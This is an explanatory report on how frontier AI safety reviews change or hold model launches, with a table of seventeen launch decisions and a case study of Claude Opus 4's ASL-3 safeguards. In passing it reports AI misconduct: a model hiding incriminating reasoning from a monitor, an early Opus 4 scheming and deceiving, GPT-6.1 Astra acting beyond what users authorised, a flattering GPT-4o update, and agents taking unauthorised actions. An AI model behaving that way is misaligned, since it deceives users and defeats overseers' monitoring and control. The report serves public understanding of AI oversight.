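# Why frontier AI safety reviews usually change a launch instead of stopping it

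## What a safety review before launch can decide

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Before a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind puts one on sale, it runs a safety review. Staff and outside specialists test the model for dangerous abilities and bad conduct, then report the results to the people who decide on the launch. Anthropic published the first rules for these reviews in September 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write their own. Twelve companies had published such rules by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. California law now requires large developers to have such rules.

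Safety reviews rarely stop a launch. Usually the company adds protections, limits who can use the model or moves the date, and then launches. This could mean that the reviews work because the company fixes the problems that would have justified stopping the launch, or that the reviewers never had the power to stop it.

### From tests to a decision

A review begins with capability tests, which measure what the model can do without its safeguards. Testers use a version that refuses almost nothing, because they can't measure a model's knowledge of nerve agents if it refuses to discuss them. Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, describes an ideal test in which determined novices try to make a biological weapon using basic equipment, the model and a search engine, and are compared with a group that works without the model. That test is too dangerous to run. Testers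 can have the novices work on a harmless stand-in for the pathogen, but this is still slow and expensive. They can also have a human expert play the role of a future AI model in a chat with novices, to learn where the novices get stuck. Usually, they give the model written questions in biology and chemistry.

Question-based tests are easy to run, but they can only help rule out danger. A model that does badly on them is unlikely to be a good adviser to a weapons builder. Doing well doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, because it may have memorized similar answers from its training data or may still be no help with lab work. As models improve and their scores rise, the tests stop providing reassurance, and the company has to choose between running an expensive experiment and acting as if the danger were real.

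In expert red-teaming, which is less scripted, specialists in biology, computer security and other fields try to get the model to do harmful work, as a capable attacker would. Testers then attack the finished product with all its safeguards switched on. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk of a released model, such as training it to refuse, monitoring its use, limiting access, protecting the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) from theft, or running a classifier, a separate model that reads requests and answers and blocks those in a forbidden category. The worst thing testers can find is a universal jailbreak, a method of prompting that reliably defeats the safeguards across many harmful requests. Some companies set a numerical pass mark. xAI's rules, as quoted by METR, require the model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry.

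The company uses capability tests to learn how much protection the model needs, and safeguard tests to learn whether it has enough. Somebody has to judge whether the remaining risk, called the residual risk, is acceptable.

Staff put the case in writing. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the most ambitious form of this document, the safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to deploy in a specific setting. The paper also warns that a safety case cannot rule out risks nobody has thought of. For the public, the developer publishes a system card, which reports the model's tests, risks and safeguards, and sometimes a shorter summary. These documents can contain bad news. On the day it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model resisted jailbreaks better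 than the previous model but was less likely to put incriminating information into its written reasoning, which OpenAI monitors for signs of misconduct.

Senior executives handle the last step. For instance, under the Amazon policy reproduced in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), they review the safeguards report as part of a go/no-go decision. But a review can take several rounds. In Ziosi and colleagues' procedure, the developer assesses the risk, adds safeguards if it is too high, and assesses again. If the risk never becomes acceptable, the developer halts the launch or recalls the model. When a review works this way, most objections lead to engineering work before anyone has to consider stopping the launch.

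### Six possible outcomes

From the mildest to the most severe, a review can lead to the following.

| Outcome | What happens to the model |
|---|---|
| Release unchanged | Any customer can use it, under the protections that earlier models already had |
| Release with added safeguards | Any customer can use it, under new protections such as classifiers or closer monitoring |
| Restricted access | Only vetted users get it, or everyone else gets it with some functions switched off |
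| Hold | The company postpones the release until it has met a stated condition |
| Cancellation | The company decides that it will not release this particular model |
| Withdrawal after release | The company takes back a model that customers already use |

The options are ordered by how much the company gives up, which isn't the same as how much they improve safety. Releasing a model only to fifty vetted customers may reduce risk more than delaying a general release by two weeks.

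Two Anthropic launches in 2025 are examples of the two mildest outcomes. Early in the year, Anthropic judged that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not need its stronger set of protections, ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), and released the model under the ordinary ones. That spring, it was not sure whether the same was true of Claude Opus 4, and it explained at the launch that it had applied ASL-3 without having determined that the model required it. This precautionary activation followed from the one-directional tests, because the company could not show that the model was safe enough without ASL-3.

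A hold needs a condition, but the condition can be loose. In July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the company's open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download) for more safety tests and said he did not know how long they would take, in a post included in PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo*. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced two delays, both covered in Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*: a pause in the general release of new advanced models and a six-week postponement of early training for the next one. Only the pause counts as a hold on this scale. Like Altman, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, left the end date open for the training delay. He wrote that he might extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", as quoted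 in Johnson (2026), *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

Outsiders can find it hard to tell a hold from a cancellation. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that the company was choosing not to release the model, while the Associated Press's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that it was delaying the release. Both quoted OpenAI's statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". A hold can also become a cancellation without an announcement if a successor ships first.

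Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, as METR quotes it, the company would withdraw a model that it could not adequately protect and replace it with a less capable one. Developers cannot withdraw a model or restrict access to it once its weights are public, because people keep the copies they have downloaded. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that developers of open-weight models should set their warning levels more conservatively before release.

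### If-then rules

Safety frameworks, the published rules that link dangerous capabilities to safeguards, mostly follow an if-then logic. In Karnofsky's general form, if a model has capability X, the company must have protections Y in place, and it will delay if it needs time to add them. Suppose a developer is worried about attacks on water utilities. Under its framework, a model crosses the capability threshold if it breaks into at least three of ten replica control systems without human help. The developer may then put the model on general release only with a classifier that stops at least 95 of 100 attack requests in an outside test. The new model breaks into four systems and the classifier stops only 88 requests, so the developer has to delay the launch while it improves the classifier and tests again. If the next classifier stops 96, the developer can release the model under its framework.

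Nothing in that sequence calls for scrapping the model. A company that follows such a rule faithfully will add safeguards, occasionally hold a launch, and hardly ever cancel one, so the rarity of cancellations alone doesn't show that reviews are weak. Ziosi and colleagues contrast companies that add stronger protections at each threshold with companies that use thresholds as tripwires, where crossing one means "do not release". METR found conditions for halting a launch in nine of the twelve frameworks. Commercial pressure is still likely to affect the number in the example, because people chose 95 and can lower it to 85 when the launch date gets close.

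### Risk judgment or a weak veto

One explanation for the shortage of refusals is that, by the time reviewers finish, the safeguards have reduced the remaining risk to a level they can honestly accept. Amodei holds a similar view. He grants that nobody can reduce the risks to exactly zero but thinks the right choices can make them very small, in a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes and disputes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He also wrote that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop", a line quoted in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

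One plausible reason safety reviews seldom stop a launch is that a company with an if-then rule knows roughly what it will need and can start early. Karnofsky cites Anthropic's statement that several of its teams had to greatly increase hiring to have a reasonable chance of meeting ASL-3 in time. If companies plan like that, a cancelled launch is mostly a sign of bad planning, and a healthy system will have few of them.

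A rival explanation for why reviews seldom stop launches is that reviewers have little power to veto them. Reviewers work for the company or with its permission, executives make the decision, and the model is expected to earn money. A reviewer who can't stop a launch achieves more by asking for a classifier the company will agree to add than by asking for a cancellation it will refuse. The pressure to launch is real, and Scripps News reported that Amodei called the setbacks to Anthropic's launches "costly delays". Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances force its decision in ways that aren't obvious. An outsider who sees only the launch can't easily tell which of these happened.

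William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, raises a worry that doesn't fit neatly into either explanation. His *Principles for the AGI Race* argues that people with vast amounts of money or power at stake should not make such decisions alone, and that people who have spent a lot of time building something and making it safe can't be trusted to think critically about the downside. If he is right, reviewers may sincerely find a risk acceptable and be wrong, partly because they are judging safeguards they built. The two explanations can also reinforce each other, because a reviewer who knows she can't refuse a launch may come to see whatever she negotiated as good enough.

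### Five observations that help

Both explanations predict the same visible result, a launch with an extra classifier. Telling them apart takes finer evidence.

If reviewers are really judging risk, a failed safeguard test should change the launch, for example by delaying it or removing a function. If the launch goes ahead unchanged, the test served no purpose. But the company usually writes the test, and it can set the pass mark so low that no safeguard fails. Ziosi and colleagues also note that developers often leave out the safety margin that would allow for errors in the testing.

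A company may also loosen a standard shortly before a launch that would have broken it. The date of a revision is easy to find but is weak evidence of this. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework since September 2023, four of them from February to May 2026. With revisions that frequent, some will fall close to a launch by chance, and a revision may tighten a rule or drop one that had turned out to be pointless. Stronger evidence would be that the model would have failed under the old text. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the framework's third edition, objects more broadly that Anthropic can change the contents whenever it likes, so the whole arrangement rests on trust.

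A delayed launch suggests that a review has some force, but a reviewer without a veto may settle for a delay, and models also run late for ordinary engineering reasons. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a newsletter piece about Anthropic's postponed training run, adds that nobody outside the company saw the original date or can audit the new one. The piece still concludes that the schedule changed, because Anthropic's stock-market prospectus reported a delay, and a false statement there carries legal risk. Nor does an on-time launch necessarily mean that the review was weak, since the safeguards may have been ready.

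Staff objections are the most direct evidence of whether reviewers have the power to stop a launch. If executives overrule a reviewer who wanted to stop, the reviewer's veto was weak, at least on that occasion. An objection alone, however, doesn't show that anyone was overruled. Bloomberg Businessweek reported that senior safety staff warned Amodei days before the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet that the model, without the right safeguards, could help someone make bioweapons. Whether anyone overruled them depends on what the company did about safeguards before the release. Beaumont attributes the GPT-6.1 Astra decision to concerns that researchers voiced, which would mean that their objection succeeded. Cases where nobody objected are the hardest to interpret, since people who expect to be overruled may not bother to object.

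Finally, outsiders can attack the safeguards after launch. If they break through quickly, the residual risk was higher than the reviewers thought, or higher than they were free to say. A quick break is evidence of poor judgment, but it doesn't show whether the reviewers made an honest mistake or management dismissed their concern. Not every break is evidence of poor judgment, though. When Anthropic introduced ASL-3, it said that it expected people to find new jailbreaks and aimed to detect and fix them quickly.

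Each of these observations has an innocent explanation and a damning one, and only the other observations can show which fits. If a launch is delayed because a classifier failed, the standard stays the same, and outsiders then fail to break the improved version, a weak veto is a poor explanation. If a launch keeps its date after a convenient rule change and over a written objection, and the safeguards are broken within days, it is hard to call that careful judgment. A launch that happens on time, with no known objection and safeguards that hold, is the least informative, because the reviewers may never have had a reason to refuse.

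## The record since 2019: how reviewed launches have ended

Developers don't publish a list of their safety reviews with the outcome of each, so outsiders can't count how often a review changes a launch instead of stopping it. The record consists of announcements, interviews and news reports about launches that a safety concern visibly affected. It starts in February 2019, more than four years before Anthropic published the first safety framework.

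### Three early decisions

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write realistic paragraphs, but published only the smallest of its four versions. That version had 124 million parameters, while the largest had about 1.5 billion. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the decision, calls this approach staged release. The company feared that people would misuse the larger models, since larger models tend to write more coherent text. OpenAI said, in a passage quoted by VentureBeat, that staggering the releases would leave time for risk analysis and let it learn from the smaller models before acting on the larger ones.

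CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, dates the later stages to May, August and November. OpenAI said in August that it planned to release the full model in a few months, but that a finding from a research partner, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, could change that plan. Synced (2019) reported that by November OpenAI had found that people thought GPT-2's text convincing, that someone could adapt the model for misuse, and that machine-written text was hard to detect. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and it released the full model nine months after the announcement.

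Most of those findings were bad news, so OpenAI seems to have relied on the lack of observed misuse. That is weak support for releasing the largest model, because the public had only been able to use the smaller ones. But withholding it was also becoming less useful as other people became able to build the same thing. CSET recounts that several researchers reproduced GPT-2 in whole or in part, and that one of them, Connor Leahy, announced that he would publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI. OpenAI conceded that motivated people can replicate a language model without waiting for its release.

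Anthropic had much more money at stake when it withheld the first Claude in the summer of 2022. The company had about 50 employees and had just trained a chatbot more powerful than anything Amodei had seen. According to TIME, he decided against releasing it and kept testing it internally. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later and set off an investment boom. TIME reported that Amodei's decision likely cost Anthropic billions of dollars.

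Amodei gave two reasons in *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, an interview at the Council on Foreign Relations. Anthropic wasn't sure of the model's safety properties, and it wasn't sure it wanted to start a race. A safety review can help only with the first, because more testing might show whether Claude was safe to use but not how OpenAI or Google would respond to its release. The race began anyway, and Amodei told TIME that he suspected he had made the right choice but that it was "not totally clear-cut".

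TIME describes a decision not to release Claude, while Amodei described a delay of roughly six months. Anthropic later sold Claude, so it makes sense to count this as a hold. It is the best early evidence that a developer will accept a large loss for caution, though Amodei offered the example after his host asked how he would answer a cynic who thought Anthropic's mission was marketing. It is weak evidence about the power of reviewers, because the chief executive himself wanted to wait and nobody had to overrule him.

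GPT-4 fits better as a release with added safeguards than as another long hold, because nothing public shows that safety work made it late. OpenAI finished the main training run in August 2022 and released the model in March 2023, and said it had spent six months making it safer. But OpenAI had not announced an earlier release date, and some gap between training and launch is normal. In an interview covered in The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*, Amodei described the usual sequence as months of initial training, then fine-tuning with human feedback, then internal tests and outside audits.

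### Adult mode, Muse and Gemini 4 Argon

Motives are harder to separate in some recent cases. In October 2025, Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotic content to age-verified adults. OpenAI shelved this "adult mode" in March 2026 without setting a new date. The details here come from The Daily Perspective's *OpenAI shelves ChatGPT adult mode, pivoting away from consumer gambles* (2026), a machine-written article, and deserve some caution. It reports that OpenAI's wellness advisers unanimously opposed the launch, partly because users might become emotionally dependent on the chatbot, and that the age-prediction system mistook minors for adults about 12 percent of the time.

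The same article reports that investors considered adult mode a distraction from selling software to businesses. OpenAI was moving its whole strategy in that direction, and within days it also shut down Sora, its video generator. Safety and commercial arguments both weighed against adult mode, so the outcome doesn't show whether the advisers could have stopped it if investors had wanted it.

Meta's one known hold became public because its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, mentioned it in an argument. On September 15, 2026, he wrote that Meta had delayed Muse for several months to focus on safety and security. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) calls Muse an AI model, while Infobae's *Zuckerberg cree que cada empresa tiene "la responsabilidad para avanzar al ritmo necesario"* (2026) calls it a personal AI agent, software that carries out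 tasks for its user. Zuckerberg did not say when the delay began, what testers had found or what Meta had changed.

Zuckerberg was replying to Amodei's call, a few days earlier, for the industry to slow down. He argued that every company can set a safe pace by itself, and used Muse as his example. That argument gave him an obvious reason to describe the delay as a safety measure. It may still have been one, but outsiders have only his word for it.

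Google planned from the start to restrict Gemini 4 Argon. It announced the model on September 30, 2026, and gave it first to cybersecurity partners in a programme called Fairwind. Google vets these organisations, admits only approved teams and forbids them to share their access, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*. Google gave no date for a public release but said paying customers would get access next. Xataka's *Google ha presentado Gemini 4 pero casi nadie puede usarlo* (2026) reported that these customers would have to wait until the model passed more safety tests.

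Developers and subscribers to Google's paid plans waited two weeks for Gemini 4 Argon. Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app* reported in October that both groups could now use it. Free users still had no access, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*. Neither report mentions a test result or a new safeguard that explains the timing. The tests may have gone well, but Google may also have simply wanted a staggered launch.

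### Seventeen decisions

These and the better-known cases make seventeen publicly documented launch decisions from 2019 to December 2026 in which safety was an issue. The outcomes follow the scale from an unchanged release to a withdrawal.

| Date | Developer and product | Stated reason | Outcome | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2019 | OpenAI, GPT-2 | Misuse of convincing machine-written text | Hold | Nine months for the full model |
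| Summer 2022 | Anthropic, first Claude | Uncertain safety, fear of starting a race | Hold | About six months |
| Mar 2023 | OpenAI, GPT-4 | Harmful answers and misuse | Release with added safeguards | No missed date known |
| May 2024 | OpenAI, GPT-4o | Risk within OpenAI's limits | Release unchanged | None |
| Feb 2025 | Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No need for ASL-3 | Release unchanged | None known |
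| Apr 2025 | OpenAI, GPT-4o update | Excessive flattery of users | Withdrawal after release | None before launch |
| May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Need for ASL-3 uncertain | Release with added safeguards | None known |
| Jul 2025 | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | Possible help with biological weapons | Release with added safeguards | None known |
| Jul 2025 | OpenAI, open-weight model | More safety tests | Hold | About three weeks |
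| Dec 2025 | Google, Gemini 3 Deep Think | Safety evaluations | Hold | Length not given |
| Mar 2026 | OpenAI, ChatGPT adult mode | Emotional dependence, access by minors | Hold | No end date |
| Apr 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview and Fable 5 | Skill at finding and exploiting software flaws | Restricted access | About four months |
| By Sep 2026 | Meta, Muse | Safety and security | Hold | Several months |
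| Sep 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Skill at cyberattacks | Restricted access | Length unclear |
| Sep 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Acting beyond what the user authorised | Hold or cancellation | No end date |
| Sep 2026 | Google, Gemini 4 Argon | Further safety tests | Restricted access | Two weeks |
| Nov 2026 | Anthropic, new frontier models | Misuse detection below the desired standard | Hold | No end date |

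Seven of the seventeen reviewed launches were put on hold, and GPT-6.1 Astra was either an eighth hold or the only cancellation. Three products were released with added safeguards, three with restricted access, and two unchanged. OpenAI withdrew one update after release.

A hold is the most common outcome in the table, but most holds ended with the product reaching users, which is consistent with the idea that reviews rarely stop a launch. Five of the seven held products later reached users, if Zuckerberg's remark means that Meta has now shipped Muse. Counting those five, fourteen products reached at least some users. The other three are adult mode, GPT-6.1 Astra and the models Anthropic held in November. All three are from 2026, and the companies gave no end date when they announced their decisions.

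Some of the classifications are debatable. GPT-2 could count as restricted access, since it was partly available throughout the nine months before its full release. Claude Mythos Preview could count as a hold, since selected organisations had access while the public waited. Reclassifying either would change the totals for those categories, but there would still be only one launch that might count as cancelled.

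OpenAI accounts for nine of the decisions, Anthropic for five, Google for two, Meta for one and xAI for none. xAI's founder, Elon Musk, supported the call for a slowdown, according to Infobae, but there seems to be no public report of xAI holding back or restricting a model before launch on safety grounds. This could mean that its reviews found nothing serious, that it fixed problems without announcing them or that it gave safety less weight.

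The table also overstates how often holds happen, because journalists report a delayed model more readily than a routine one. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the research organisation GovAI, covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. In the same period, those companies are known to have held four models for safety reasons (GPT-2, the first Claude, OpenAI's open-weight model and Gemini 3 Deep Think), equal to about 1 percent of the number of releases.

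That figure is probably too low as a rate for frontier models, since a list of 375 releases must include many small or minor ones that raised few concerns. If only one release in ten was at the frontier, the rate would be closer to 11 percent. Both rates are consistent with the claim that reviews usually change a launch instead of stopping it. The claim that companies almost never hold a frontier model is less certain, and it gets weaker in 2026.

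Xataka argues that companies used to open a model to everyone at launch but now release their most capable models first to people they trust. GovAI's list supports this with two more OpenAI releases from early 2026, GPT-5.5 Cyber and GPT Rosalind, which went only to selected users. The table leaves them out because they are specialist models, but including them would raise the number of restricted releases to five. Ordinary launches also continued. Tech Trenches, the newsletter that doubted Anthropic's postponed training run, notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and new versions of Fable and Mythos in November. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) sums up both companies' restrictions and pauses with the words "neither is stopping".

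### Delays with other causes

Many models were delayed for reasons unrelated to a safety review. Xataka On's *New Large Generative AI Models Face Continuous Delays* attributes OpenAI's postponement of GPT-5 to disappointing performance gains and enormous development costs. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in its place. The same article describes Meta's postponement of Llama 4 Behemoth, its most ambitious model at the time, as another sign that progress was getting harder. Counting such delays as safety holds would greatly overstate reviewers' power.

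A company can also release a model in one region while delaying or withholding it in another. GovAI found 68 releases that were delayed or withheld in the European Union or the United Kingdom, and it tentatively attributed 56 of them to regulation, mostly data protection law. For nine others, the main causes included a shortage of computing power, missing language support and products that weren't ready. In these cases, the company was deciding where to sell a model it had already judged fit to sell in the United States.

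Governments can also force a withdrawal. Anthropic suspended access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for almost three weeks in June 2026 to comply with US export controls, according to Xataka. The table omits this case because Anthropic was obeying an order, and the suspension doesn't show whether its reviewers could have demanded one.

Pauses in training are harder to classify. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic had stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents it disclosed in late July. Such a pause can delay a launch, but it is a decision about how to build a model, not whether to sell it. GPT-6 Astra is in the table because OpenAI also restricted what customers could do with it.

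### Models nobody hears about

A company that drops a model before announcing it has no reason to tell anyone. If reviewers object early enough, managers may change the plan or abandon the model months before setting a launch date, and the public record will show nothing. Strong reviewers could therefore have fewer publicly known refusals than weak ones.

Outsiders can learn little about a model's fate even after a company has announced it, as with Claude 3.5 Opus. Anthropic planned to release it in 2024, then removed it from its website. According to a Bloomberg report quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, a spokesperson called this a marketing decision to list only available models. Amodei still intended to release it but would not give a date, and The Decoder reported only that it would arrive "at some point". The next Opus model to appear was Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. Poor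 performance or high running costs would be enough to explain why Anthropic skipped 3.5 Opus. Google likewise skipped Gemini 3.5 Pro and released Argon instead, as Engadget noted. Either company could conceivably have cancelled its model on safety grounds, but there is no public evidence that it did.

Late disclosure can also change the historical record. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that OpenAI's delay might be the first public example of a leading company slowing a model specifically because of cyber risk. Tech Trenches cites Amodei's statement that October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June. Anthropic had revealed the model's hacking ability in April, but the length of the delay only became public in October.

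*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) makes a broader claim, that Anthropic has given up revenue or much of its lead "at many points". The table has only a few Anthropic decisions with an obvious commercial cost. Amodei may be counting choices that never became public or costs that don't involve a launch, or he may be generous to his own company, and nobody outside Anthropic can check which.

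Companies also choose how to explain the decisions they disclose. They may cite safety rather than a shortage of computing power because safety sounds better. Xataka observes that restricting access protects a company's competitive advantage as well as the public, because rivals have fewer chances to copy the model. Conversely, a company might blame marketing or product strategy if admitting a safety problem would worry customers or invite a lawsuit.

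Competition gives companies a reason to keep safety delays short. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a statement saying that no company could risk slowing down alone. If they are right, secret cancellations of finished models should be rare, since each one would waste an expensive training run and give rivals time to catch up. Even a few would matter, though. Ten would be fewer than 3 percent of the releases GovAI counted, but more than all the holds in the table.

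## Claude Opus 4, 2025: stronger safeguards before the need was shown

In May 2025, Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. It had reported in October 2024 that it was already building them. After safety concerns about the previous model, it decided to apply them to its next frontier model.

### The warning about Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Senior safety staff sent Amodei their warning about bioweapons in mid-February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was days from release and he was closing an investment round that valued Anthropic at more than $60 billion. Bloomberg Businessweek made the episode public on May 19 in a profile of Amodei, which also ran as Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Racks Up Billions in Sales as ‘Ethical’ AI Alternative* (2025).

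Anthropic's frontier red team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, was at a security conference in Santa Cruz, California. Its members ran tests in a hotel room with outside biosecurity experts while Amodei followed by video. They offered to work through the night and finish in 72 hours to keep the launch on schedule. Amodei told them they would do a bad job at that pace and should take longer. After almost a week, they concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared. Anthropic released it a little later than planned, under its ordinary protections, ASL-2.

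The reviewers who objected got more time than they had asked for, and nobody overruled them. But this flattering account comes largely from Amodei, who called the short delay "painful", and it doesn't show what he would have done if the tests had gone badly. Because the ASL-3 protections weren't in place, Anthropic's own rules would then have required it to weaken the model, block some of its answers or withhold it, in the middle of a funding round.

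Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was far enough below the threshold to stay at ASL-2, but showed some improvement on tasks related to biological weapons. After that launch, Anthropic decided to put ASL-3 protections on its next most advanced model, even if it had not yet determined that the model needed them. It wanted the protections ready before its rules required them, and it expected to need practice in running them. Anthropic had therefore decided on stronger safeguards, the main consequence of the Opus 4 review, before the review was over.

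### Tests of Opus 4

A model crosses the ASL-3 threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic concentrated on biology, where it thought the consequences could be largest, and relied on government bodies in the United States and Britain for the rest. It published the results in its *System Card* (2025), which also covers Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released with Opus 4.

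The most direct test was an uplift trial, which measures how much a model improves people's performance. Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten outside participants up to two days to write a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only ordinary internet resources, while the others could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The control group averaged 25 percent, the Sonnet 4 group 42 percent and the Opus 4 group 63 percent. Anthropic divided each Claude group's score by the control group's and reported an uplift of 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4.

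Anthropic had decided that an uplift of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's uplift was within the acceptable range. But the groups were very small, and Anthropic gave a margin of 13 percentage points either way for both the control group and the Opus 4 group. If the control group's true average had been 20 percent, the same Opus 4 score would have meant an uplift of 3.15, above the 2.8 limit. Anthropic judged the result too close to that limit to rule out the need for ASL-3. On the other hand, every participant made critical errors, and Anthropic considers a written plan a much weaker test than a real attempt, which also takes materials, persistence and lab skills.

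This trial could not have reached the upper threshold, because the control group scored 25 percent and even perfect plans would have produced an uplift of only 4. Anthropic gave a "raw uplift" of 0.8 as an alternative threshold, but if that means the difference between the two scores, it could not have exceeded 0.75. So the trial could clear a model or leave it in doubt, but could hardly have shown that it was dangerous. Still, Anthropic's competitors had disclosed less. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers that July and listed such a trial only for Anthropic.

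The other biological tests gave mixed results.

| Test | Anthropic's line | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift in planning a bioweapon | Acceptable up to 2.8, significant added risk from 5 | 1.53 | 1.70 | 2.53 |
| Long virology task 1 | Below 0.50 rules the threshold out, above 0.80 rules it in | Slightly below Sonnet 4 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Long virology task 2 | Same as task 1 | Slightly below Sonnet 4 | 0.635 | 0.72 |
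| Weapons questions answered better than experts | 27 of 33 | 18 | 17 | 17 |

In the virology tasks, Opus 4 worked alone through the many steps of acquiring a pathogen, including designing lab protocols. It scored above Anthropic's danger threshold on one task and in the uncertain middle range on the other. On the weapons questions, it did slightly worse than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though Anthropic considered the human grading unreliable. In another test, models had to design DNA fragments that would assemble into a virus and also get past the screening that DNA suppliers use. No model met both requirements, though each met one.

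Some tests had stopped being useful. Anthropic regarded one set of virology questions with images as saturated because even Claude 3.7 Sonnet had beaten the expert average of 22.1 percent. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that most published multiple-choice tests of biological risk had saturated quickly, but treats this one as an exception, presumably because models were still far from a perfect score.

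Deloitte's biosecurity specialists spent three days trying to get help with weapons development from Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. They reported a substantially higher risk from Opus 4 in certain parts of the process, but the model also made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. They saw some improvement in Sonnet 4, but not enough to increase harm. Several outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 behaved qualitatively differently from any model they had tried.

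The gap between Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 was real, but Anthropic still had to decide how much uncertainty to accept. Sonnet 4 had also scored in the uncertain middle range on both virology tasks, and Anthropic had used an earlier, probably weaker version of it in the uplift trial. The company planned more tests but did not expect them to change its decision, and it released Sonnet 4 under ASL-2. A stricter reviewer could have argued that nobody had ruled out the danger for Sonnet 4 either.

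Apollo Research, an outside reviewer that tests models for deception, advised against deploying an early version of Opus 4 because it schemed and deceived too often, according to a reader's comment on a repost of an article by the newsletter Obsolete. Anthropic released a later version, and the commenter thought it strange that the company had not asked Apollo to test it. Without that test, outsiders can't know whether Apollo would have withdrawn its objection.

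### Acting on doubt

Anthropic's frontier red team wrote a report on the evidence, and a separate internal team, Alignment Stress Testing, wrote a critique of it. Both documents went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the safety framework. These two made the final decision on which safeguards each model needed. They chose ASL-3 for Opus 4 because they could not rule out that it had crossed the threshold.

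That phrase mattered because Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the framework in force at the time, required staff to show that a model was far enough below the threshold for ASL-2 protections to be sufficient. If they failed, the company had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold, so inconclusive tests were enough to trigger the stronger protections.

In Perrigo's *New Claude Model Triggers Safeguards at Anthropic* (2025), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company strengthened its safeguards because the model might help a novice terrorist make a far more destructive weapon than he otherwise could. Kaplan said that Anthropic was "not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky", but that the model was close enough to being risky that the company couldn't rule it out.

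This approach is sensible when tests can't prove that a model is dangerous. A company that waited for proof would keep releasing models under weak protections while its scientists argued about small trials. But like other if-then rules, it gives the company few occasions to refuse a launch. If the ASL-3 safeguards had been late, the policy would still have let the two decision-makers approve temporary measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking certain answers or switching to a weaker model for dangerous subjects. Anthropic wrote that, with such measures available, stronger restrictions "should rarely be necessary".

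Anthropic also had to confirm that Opus 4 did not need the next level, ASL-4, which addresses the risk of a model helping experts and state weapons programmes. It was more confident about this conclusion. A biosecurity expert spent two days with the model and found it about as useful as Claude 3.7 Sonnet for designing new threats. Opus 4 scored clearly below the danger threshold on four of six computational biology tests, and Anthropic suspected that models had done well on some of the tasks by looking up known answers.

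### What ASL-3 added

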